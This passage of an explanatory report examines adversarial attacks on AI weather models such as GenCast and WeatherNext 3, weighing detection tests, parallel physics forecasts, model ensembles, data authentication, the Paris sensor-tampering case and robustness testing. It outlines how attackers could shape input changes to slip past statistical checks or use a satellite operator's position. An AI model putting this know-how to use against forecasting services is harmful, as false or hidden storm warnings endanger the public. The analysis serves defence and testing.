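The published rates are close to those in the bottom row, so the threshold was probably very strict. A weather centre could tolerate 15 false alarms a year, and at that rate the test would catch more than half of typical wind attacks.

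The test would only work if the centre knew the natural variance to within about 0.1%. Imgrund and colleagues say that this variance is neither constant nor precisely known. If it drifts by 1% from day to day, no threshold can reliably detect an increase of 0.16%. Errors at neighbouring grid points are also similar, so the 5 million values contain less information than the calculation assumes. The attack is detectable in principle, but the test would probably fail in practice because the variance is unknown.

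Imgrund and colleagues' single test can't establish their broader conclusion that statistical detection in general is not viable. It measures only the total amount of noise, while the attack works through the noise's pattern. A test on GenCast's internal values might catch the attack, since Ueyama and colleagues found that it makes those values abnormal. But an attacker who knew about such a test could search for changes that pass it, as the steered changes in the same study probably would.

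Imgrund and colleagues point out that a more robust model might force attackers to add more noise, which would make the attacks easier to detect. In this idealised setting, doubling the noise needed for a wind attack raises the detection rate from 4% to 79% at the strictest threshold (right-hand column of the table). A modest gain in robustness from adversarial training could therefore be more useful with a good detection test than on its own.

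### Why recall is not enough

Deng and colleagues tested three general-purpose anomaly detectors on attacks against their small FourCastNet. They split each input into broad patterns and fine detail, as FABLE does, and gave the detectors statistics on each part. Recall is the share of altered inputs that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that were altered. These are the results against FABLE.

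| Detector | What it treats as abnormal | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Inputs that the usual patterns reproduce poorly | 7% | 66% |
| Local outlier factor | Inputs in a sparser region than their neighbours | 53% | 64% |
| Isolation forest | Inputs that a few random splits separate from the rest | 95% | 65% |

Isolation forest had high recall, but it also flagged about 51 clean inputs for every 95 altered ones it caught. If the test set held equal numbers of clean and altered inputs, the detector flagged about half of the clean ones. At that rate, a centre that runs four analyses a day would get about two false alarms daily. With one real attack a year, only about 1 alarm in 770 would be genuine, because precision falls when attacks are rarer than they were in the test.

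The precision is also nearly the same for all three detectors, although their recall ranges from 7% to 95%. Flagging inputs at random would give this result if about two-thirds of the test inputs were altered, so the detectors may have done no better than chance. Deng and colleagues suggest that defenders need more sophisticated methods such as isolation forest, but these figures don't support using it as an alarm in a working weather service.

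Detectors do better against crude attacks. Principal component analysis caught all the inputs with random noise, with 97% precision, and 36% of those from a single-step attack, with 91% precision. The chi-square test caught nearly all the older attacks on GenCast, except that it caught only 46% of the temperature attacks that used the robot-control method.

Mahendran and colleagues accept that a careful attacker could get past monitoring but argue that it still limits what the attacker can do. They propose comparing the distribution of input values with past data, and checking that each state is physically consistent with the previous one and with nearby stations. They report no tests of these proposals. The results on crude attacks support their general argument, since an attacker who must avoid detection needs more skill and has to keep the changes small.

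### A second forecast from physics

A service can check the forecast as well as the input. Imgrund and colleagues consider running an NWP model as a check only when the AI model predicts extreme weather, which would save computing on other days. This check would miss an attack that hides a storm, because a forecast of calm weather wouldn't trigger it. Disagreement between the two models also wouldn't prove an attack, since AI models have predicted some extreme events earlier and more accurately than NWP.

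Running both the physics-based model and the AI model every time solves the problem of the hidden storm, because a forecaster can compare the two forecasts and see the storm in the physics-based one even when the AI forecast doesn't show it. ECMWF and NOAA already run both models, so the comparison would add little computing.

Running AI and physics-based forecasts in parallel would still leave the question of which to believe. The size of the disagreement should help, although a careful attacker would keep it small. A weather service could search its archive to find how often the two forecasts differ by, say, 10 m/s of wind two days ahead. Forecasters could investigate every case if this happens only a few times a year, but the check would be much less useful if it happens every week. Imgrund and colleagues, who consider parallel running inadequate in the long term, give no such count.

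Agreement between the AI and physics-based forecasts is limited evidence that either is right, because both models usually start from the same analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere's current state. If an attacker alters the analysis to exploit a fault in the AI model, the physics-based forecast should stay roughly right and differ visibly from the AI forecast. But both forecasts will be wrong if the attack relies on the atmosphere's real sensitivity to small changes in its starting state.

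A weather service can also combine AI and physics-based forecasts in one ensemble, as NOAA does in HGEFS, which has 31 members of each kind. If an attack removed a storm from every AI member but the storm remained in every physics-based one, the ensemble would still give a 50% chance of the storm, which is enough for a warning. It would also give a 50% chance of a fake storm that an attacker had added to every AI member, but this is a reasonable tradeoff because an unnecessary warning usually does less harm than a missing one.

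### Combining AI models

Running several AI models would take far less computing than running a physics-based ensemble. Mahendran and colleagues argue, without testing it, that there may be no change within the normal noise that fools all the models at once, and that if a change fools only some, the wider spread of forecasts would warn the forecaster.

A simple calculation suggests that the protection would be modest. Suppose there are *m* models, and each one's forecast for the target city responds to small changes like a weighted sum of the inputs, with a gradient of length *G*. Suppose also that their weaknesses are completely unrelated, so that the gradients are at right angles to one another. The attacker can add up the harmful patterns for all the models. To shift every forecast by *s*, the combined change needs a length of

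$$\|\delta\|=\sqrt{m}\,\frac{s}{G}.$$

To fool four models, an attacker needs to make a change to the input only twice as large as for one. If the service uses the median of five models, the attacker has to fool only three, which takes a change 1.7 times as large. The search needs more computing, but an attacker can easily supply it. Doubling the size of the change could still matter if the service also has a good test for added noise.

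Real models probably have related weaknesses, since most were trained on ERA5. The only direct evidence is a test by Ueyama and colleagues, in which an attack on GenCast also worked on GraphCast in two of three examples, although the two models differ in design. Three examples are too few to estimate reliably how often attacks transfer, but they show that a service can't count on a second AI model to expose an attack on the first.

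A physics-based model is a better partner because it isn't trained on ERA5 and gradients through it are harder to compute. NOAA's AIGFS would be a poor partner for GraphCast because it is a fine-tuned version of GraphCast. A large ensemble from a single model helps even less. All its members use the same weights, and the attack on GenCast moved the median of five forecasts.

### Using only trusted data

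Imgrund and colleagues recommend that military and space operations, among others, use only data from sources they trust and have thoroughly checked. They accept that this may make forecasts less accurate but don't estimate by how much.

The loss would depend on which sources a service excluded. US, European and Chinese agencies operate 66 of the satellites in the count. A European service would lose 5% of these if it rejected the three Chinese satellites, and 79% if it accepted only European ones. The number of satellites is a poor guide to forecast skill, because one satellite may observe places or times that the others miss. A weather centre could measure the loss of skill by rerunning a season of past forecasts without a given source and comparing the errors.

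Giving a doubtful source less weight is a milder option. In the earlier example, where a town's short forecast was 18 °C and its thermometer read 20 °C, giving the thermometer a quarter of the weight instead of half would lower the analysis from 19 °C to 18.5 °C. This halves the reading's influence whether it is false or accurate.

Authentication avoids this loss because it excludes no genuine data. A digital signature on each message would let the weather centre detect changes made in transit. Imgrund and colleagues also list sabotage by insiders, break-ins at ground control centres, security flaws in the satellites, and deliberate manipulation by the operator. A signature wouldn't help if the operator signed false data or an intruder controlled the signing computer.

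Ordinary computer security covers some of these cases. Mahendran and colleagues recommend strict access control and encrypted processing of satellite data, and describe how ECMWF divides its data-centre network into separate security zones. These measures would also make it harder for an attacker to alter finished forecast files, as in the Cyc-Attack study.

### The Paris temperature sensor

Someone may be able to falsify weather data by tampering with a sensor, without breaking into a computer. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the official sensor at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport jumped to 22 °C on the evening of 6 April, after averaging 18 °C that afternoon, and then fell back. A user of the betting platform Polymarket won $14,000 on that day's temperature. The sensor reached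 22 °C again on 15 April, and a bet on that reading won $20,000.

Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) gives slightly different figures for the first bet: a reading of 21 °C and winnings of $16,500. It also reports that the temperature rose by four degrees in 12 minutes while other stations recorded no similar rise. The sensor stood beside a public road behind a one-metre fence, and no camera covered it.

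Météo-France, the national weather agency, sent technicians to inspect the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The agency said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) that it based the complaint on physical findings on the instrument as well as the sensor data. NPR (2026) reported that the trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. People on weather and betting forums suspected a hairdryer or a lighter, but the cause was still unconfirmed when these reports appeared in late April.

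If someone did heat the sensor, they altered data rather than attacking a forecasting model. The bet depended on a single reading, so the bettor didn't need gradients or knowledge of any model. A weather centre would combine that reading with many others. Existing consistency checks are also meant to detect errors like a four-degree jump at one station, and volunteers at the French weather association Infoclimat noticed both spikes. The case is not evidence that a small, coordinated change could pass through data assimilation.

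The Paris case is evidence that some people may be willing to tamper with weather instruments for fairly small sums, and that an official sensor can be easy to reach. Authentication would not have helped, because a heated thermometer correctly measures the hot air around it, and a digital signature would confirm that the reading came from the real instrument. Comparing readings from nearby stations is a better defence. But Polymarket moved its Paris bets to a sensor at Le Bourget airport from 19 April, according to Clubic, so they still depended on one station.

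### Should model weights stay public?

The attacks on GenCast, FourCastNet and GraphCast all used the model's weights to compute gradients. Imgrund and colleagues expect that keeping the weights of future models private would hinder attackers considerably. Mahendran and colleagues write that published details of data assimilation, error checks and known weaknesses can also help attackers. Explanations of individual forecasts may show an attacker which inputs matter most.

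However, secrecy can't protect a model whose weights are already public, and it may do little to protect close relatives of that model. An attacker can also train a substitute on ERA5, which anyone can download. Training U-Cast took only 8.2 days on one H200 processor, well within the means of the states that Imgrund and colleagues have in mind. Nobody has shown how well an attack developed on such a substitute would work against an operational model, so the value of secrecy is uncertain.

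Public weights help defenders. Outside researchers found these weaknesses because they could download the models and attack them. Imgrund and colleagues published their code and had begun discussing the problem with GenCast's developers. Most of the low-compute experiments that would settle whether adversarial training works, such as fine-tuning a small model on attacked examples, also depend on open models and code. Mahendran and colleagues note that openness helps people correct errors and other organisations build on the forecasts. They don't regard it as dangerous in itself, because in most cases an attacker would still need a security breach to alter the data.

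Publishing model weights therefore seems the better policy for now. The most widely used models are already public, so withholding new weights would probably slow down defenders more than a determined state attacker. Withholding could become the better choice if a service developed a model unlike any public one and tests showed that attacks developed on other models didn't work against it.

### Forecasts straight from measurements

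Data assimilation is currently one of the main obstacles for an attacker, but some newer models remove this step. ECMWF's GraphDOP learns to forecast directly from observations. *Multimodal Spatiotemporal Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Latent Video Flow-matching* (2026) starts its forecasts from weather station, ship, buoy and balloon observations, and compares them with forecasts from GraphDOP and ECMWF's physics-based system. Its method accepts only instruments that directly measure a variable in ERA5, such as temperature or wind, whereas GraphDOP can also use the raw radiation that satellites record.

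Imgrund and colleagues warned that, with such a model, an attacker can compute gradients for individual measurements and then alter only the ones they control. The service also loses a safeguard, because nothing pulls outlying measurements back towards a short physics-based forecast. A developer who wanted a similar check would have to add it in front of the new model.

WeatherNext 3, Google's latest global weather model, does this only in part. The model, described in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), is already in operation. It takes two analyses six hours apart and the 12 latest hourly images from geostationary satellites, which each stay above a fixed point on the equator. Each image has 11 channels on a 0.1-degree grid, so the 12 images contain up to about 850 million values, roughly 85 times GenCast's whole input.

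The satellite images are much more recent than the analysis. At 14:00 UTC, the newest analysis is from 06:00, which the developers bring forward to 08:00 with a two-hour physics-based forecast. The newest image is from 13:00, so the five images from 09:00 onwards have no analysis from the same hour. The model also predicts future satellite images and feeds them back in at each step, so a false image could affect the whole rollout.

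This design could give the operator of a geostationary satellite more influence than the attacker had in the GenCast study, where about 100 satellites supplied data. WeatherNext 3's images combine data from several satellites into one global picture. If each part of the picture comes from a single satellite, its operator controls every pixel in that part, and no other satellite's measurements of the same place dilute the operator's changes.

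Timing might be easier for the attacker too. The satellite's operator would already have the published analysis and its own new image, so it would lack only the latest images from other satellites and wouldn't have to guess the coming analysis. Images reach the model about an hour after the satellites take them. The GenCast search took less computing than a single 15-day forecast, which Imgrund and colleagues say the latest AI systems can produce in under ten minutes on one computer. WeatherNext 3 is a larger model with a much larger input, so a search would take longer, but an hour might be enough. But WeatherNext 3 produces a new forecast every hour, so the attacker would have to sustain the deception across 24 forecasts a day instead of four.

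Ground sensors have less direct influence on WeatherNext 3. It is trained to predict station temperatures but does not take them as inputs, so a heated thermometer could affect a forecast only through the analysis. The operational version was trained on data up to 30 June 2026, including readings from about 5,000 airport stations. Those could include the false readings from Paris, but a few values out of hundreds of millions would make no noticeable difference.

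Models that read measurements directly may also be easier to check. Mahendran and colleagues expect that explanation methods could show how much each observation contributes to a GraphDOP forecast. A service could also repeat a forecast of extreme weather, leaving out one satellite each time. If the storm disappeared only when a particular satellite was missing, forecasters would know which data to examine. This wouldn't prove an attack, because that satellite might be the only one that had observed the storm. The same check could be run on forecasts of calm weather, where a storm hidden by false data would reappear once those data were removed. If the model instead started from an analysis produced by data assimilation, the centre would have to produce a new analysis for every satellite it left out, which would take far more computing.

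## How can a model's robustness be measured before it is used?

A developer can measure a model's robustness by attacking it and recording the smallest change to the input that produces a false forecast. Imgrund and colleagues call such testing a more practical remedy than adversarial training. They recommend that developers test new models against attacks like theirs and aim for robustness as well as accuracy.

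Testing lets a developer with several candidate designs drop the ones that are easiest to mislead, though it doesn't make any of them more robust. If developers keep doing this, attackers should need more noise to mislead the models in use. Testing takes far less computing than adversarial training, but a weak test can make a vulnerable model look safe.

### The noise threshold

A usable measure of robustness is the noise threshold, the smallest perturbation that moves a forecast past a stated limit, such as the wind speed at which a weather service issues a warning. The threshold is expressed as a fraction of the typical error in an analysis.

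Imgrund and colleagues estimated thresholds by running a separate search at each of several noise levels between 0.02% and 0.25%, then drawing straight lines between the results. For example, if an attack raises the wind by 8 m/s at a noise level of 0.07% and by 14 m/s at 0.13%, the threshold for a 10 m/s rise is 0.09%. Five noise levels spread from 0.02% to 0.25% would each be almost twice the last. With five searches, a developer could instead narrow the threshold to within about 8% by starting in the middle of the range and moving up or down after each result.

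Mahendran and colleagues suggest a similar measure for extreme events, the radius around a test input within which the model's detection of the event doesn't change. An attack can only give an upper limit on that radius, because a better search might find a smaller change that alters the detection. A published threshold therefore means little without a description of the attack.

To compare models, developers would also need to use the same estimate of analysis error. Imgrund and colleagues based theirs on the errors in GenCast's own 12-hour forecasts. If every developer used their own model's errors, a less accurate model would look easier to attack, because the same noise would be a smaller fraction of its larger error. A model with six-hour steps would probably look harder to attack, because its one-step errors are smaller. ECMWF's estimate of its own analysis error would give all models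 a common scale.

A developer should report results separately for each variable, region and lead time. The GenCast study reports thresholds by variable and latitude, but only for forecasts two days ahead. An attacker can choose the place where the model is weakest, so the developer should also report a low value, such as the tenth-lowest threshold among 100 cities. The developer should measure a separate threshold for hiding a real storm, which is the amount of noise needed to bring the forecast below the warning level.

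A high threshold is useful only if the forecasts are accurate. A model that predicts the long-term average every day is unaffected by any change to its input. Lehmann and colleagues found that Microsoft's Aurora produced realistic weather even when they started it from a picture of a cat. The model was stable, but such a forecast can't contain any information about the actual weather. Even a perfect model would have a finite threshold, because the atmosphere responds to some small changes. Running the same altered analyses through a physics-based model would give a reference value.

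### What a test costs

The search in the GenCast study took 400 network calls for each altered analysis, or 600,000 calls for 1,500 combinations of target and noise level. A developer would run these calls once for each version of a model. Adversarial training with the same attack takes 400 calls for every training example, or 24 million for one pass through about 60,000 six-hourly states.

For PARADIS, the Canadian model, 600,000 calls would take about 14% of the computing used in its main training stage, or 16 H100-days. Training it against this attack from start to finish would take about 51,000 H100-days.

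The count of 600,000 covers only about half the computing needed to test GenCast, because after each search the tester also has to run the model in full from the altered analysis to see whether the attack worked. Running five forecasts of four steps, with 40 denoising calls per step, adds 800 calls. These calls need no gradients, so together they take about as much computing as the 400 calls in the search. The check adds almost no computing for a model that makes one call per time step.

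Attacking longer forecasts takes more computing. Biegert and colleagues compared models at lead times of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days, which add up to 26 days of forecast for each starting state. Attacking all five would take 7.8 million calls, 13 times as many as attacking a two-day forecast and nearly twice the computing used in PARADIS's main training stage. To reduce this, a developer could test 20 cities instead of 100, or test the longer lead times only on the last two or three candidates.

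### Weak attacks make models look robust

Imgrund and colleagues tried two older attacks on GenCast, AdvDM (for image generators) and DP-Attacker (for robot control). Their results show how much a weak attack can distort a robustness test. The table gives the average noise needed to produce an extreme forecast, as a fraction of the background error. These values are correct only if the study's percentages are increases in total noise, which is the more likely reading.

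| Variable | Attack by Imgrund and colleagues | AdvDM | DP-Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.04 | above 0.07 | above 0.07 |
| Temperature | 0.04 | above 0.07 | below 0.07 |
| Rain | under 0.032 | above 0.07 | above 0.07 |

A developer who used only the two older attacks would have overstated the threshold by a factor of at least 1.8 for wind and 2.2 for rain. If the percentages are read the other way, the factors are at least 3 for wind and 5 for rain.

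The older attacks fail because they compute each gradient from a single denoising call at a randomly chosen noise level. The call can change the forecast only slightly at a low level but much more at a high one, so the search direction varies a lot from one draw to the next. Imgrund and colleagues used two calls per forecast step, one from each half of the noise range. The advantage of their attack grew with the noise budget, so a comparison at very small budgets would have understated it.

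Even a suitable attack can fail if the tester sets it up badly. When Arif and colleagues first restricted their attack on FourCastNet to certain variables, the gradients became so large that the search couldn't converge. They fixed this by limiting the gradient's length and adjusting the step size during the search. If they had stopped at the first attempt, they might have concluded that FourCastNet resists such attacks. They also allowed up to 1,000 attack steps, while the GenCast study allowed 50.

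Random noise is the weakest test, but researchers often use it because it is simple. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025) added varying amounts of noise to the starting state for the 2018 hurricane and examined the forecast track and intensity. Lehmann and colleagues gave several models inputs with noise as large as each variable's normal variation. Aurora and NVIDIA's SFNO removed much of the noise and then produced realistic weather. GraphCast's error grew exponentially early on, and AIFS gave mixed results.

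Differences in how the models handle random noise matter for coping with faulty data, but they don't show which model better resists attack, because random noise mostly misses the few changes to the input that do the most harm. Attacking Aurora and GraphCast in the same way would show whether the model that copes better with noise also takes a larger change to its input before its forecast is harmed.

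### Hidden gradients

A search for harmful changes can also fail even when the model is vulnerable to them, which misled many researchers working on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations and found that seven relied on making gradients hard for attacks to use. It also describes attacks that get around these defences.

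*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists three ways in which a defence can hide gradients, all of which could occur in a weather model:

- One step of the calculation has no usable gradient. If a model sets negative rainfall to zero, for example, the search for false rain may find no gradient in a dry place. The tester can replace that step with a smooth approximation during the search.
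- The model or its input contains random noise, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. The tester can average it over many runs.
- The model repeatedly takes its own output as input, so the gradient may shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The tester can shorten the chain or limit the gradient's length.

GenCast uses random noise and feeds its output back in as input, although its developers did not intend either as a defence. A simple attack might therefore make GenCast look more robust than GraphCast when it is only harder to attack.

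A search for an attack may have failed if a larger budget does less harm, if an attack with no size limit doesn't succeed nearly every time, or if a targeted attack does no better than random noise. FABLE's attack on rainfall forecasts from CLCRN, a small regional model, did no better than noise, so that result is poor evidence that CLCRN is robust.

According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a test may also be overstating robustness if attacks made without the model's gradients succeed where attacks that use them fail. A tester could compute a perturbation on GraphCast and try it on GenCast. If it did more harm than one computed on GenCast itself, the search on GenCast would need improving.

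A model can show none of these signs and still have hidden gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating a list of five common signs as a conclusive test. They are especially concerned about defences that inject random noise into the network, which often owe their apparent robustness to hidden gradients. FGN and AIFS-CRPS inject noise to create their ensembles, so their developers should be cautious about a good test result.

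Researchers responded mainly by standardising the attacks. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used by the RobustBench leaderboard. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and the fourth tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Researchers don't have to tune the attacks for each defence, which removes one way of accidentally overestimating a model's robustness.

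A weather version would need attacks that run through a whole rollout, and it would count an attack as successful when the forecast passes a set limit rather than when the predicted class changes. It could combine the GenCast attack, FABLE, a perturbation computed on another model, and a search that uses no gradients. The search would need many model runs, but a developer can do as many as the computing budget allows.

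### Averaging over randomness

A single false forecast from an ensemble model may be due to chance, so Imgrund and colleagues took the median of five. If individual wind forecasts for a city typically differ from their average by 4 m/s, the median of five is uncertain by about 2 m/s. Averaging over 100 cities reduces that uncertainty to about 0.2 m/s, so five forecasts per city are enough for an overall average.

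The first round of tests on 100 cities is not enough to identify the weakest ones. Some of the lowest thresholds will be low partly by luck, which makes the worst cases look worse than they are. The developer could retest the ten weakest cities with 50 forecasts each, which would reduce the uncertainty in each city's threshold to about 0.7 m/s.

The final check should also use random draws that were not used in the search. Otherwise the perturbation may work only with the draws it was fitted to, which would make the measured threshold too low.

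### Benchmarks and red teams

As of October 2026, there seems to be no public benchmark of how well weather models resist attacks. Mahendran and colleagues noted in February that AI developers in general lack benchmarks for attacks on a finished model's input, which pushes them towards red-teaming and penetration tests. In red-teaming, an organisation appoints a team to find and exploit weaknesses before a real attacker does.

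Existing weather benchmarks measure forecast quality, but much of their design could be reused to measure robustness. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) is a community project that compares AI and physics-based models on case studies of dangerous weather. Its events could replace the three hand-picked disasters in the GenCast study for testing whether an attacker can hide a real event. A robustness benchmark could also use the fair set-up of Biegert and colleagues, who started three AI models and a physics-based one from the same analyses at 708 times in 2022, a year none of the AI models had trained on, and scored them on the same quarter-degree grid.

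A fixed benchmark gives comparable numbers, but developers may gradually fit their designs to its attacks. They might even unknowingly favour designs with hidden gradients, because those would score well. A red team can adapt its attack to each model, but its results are harder to compare because they depend on its skill and the time it has. If a red team fails to mislead a model, that is weak evidence that the model is robust unless the same team has succeeded against similar models.

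Red teams can also test parts of the forecasting system that an attack on the finished analysis bypasses. A weather centre could let its team alter one satellite's readings in a copy of the data assimilation system and check whether the harmful pattern remains in the analysis. An outside group would struggle to do this without the centre's software and data. If the pattern rarely remained, the noise threshold measured on the finished analysis would understate how hard a real attack is.
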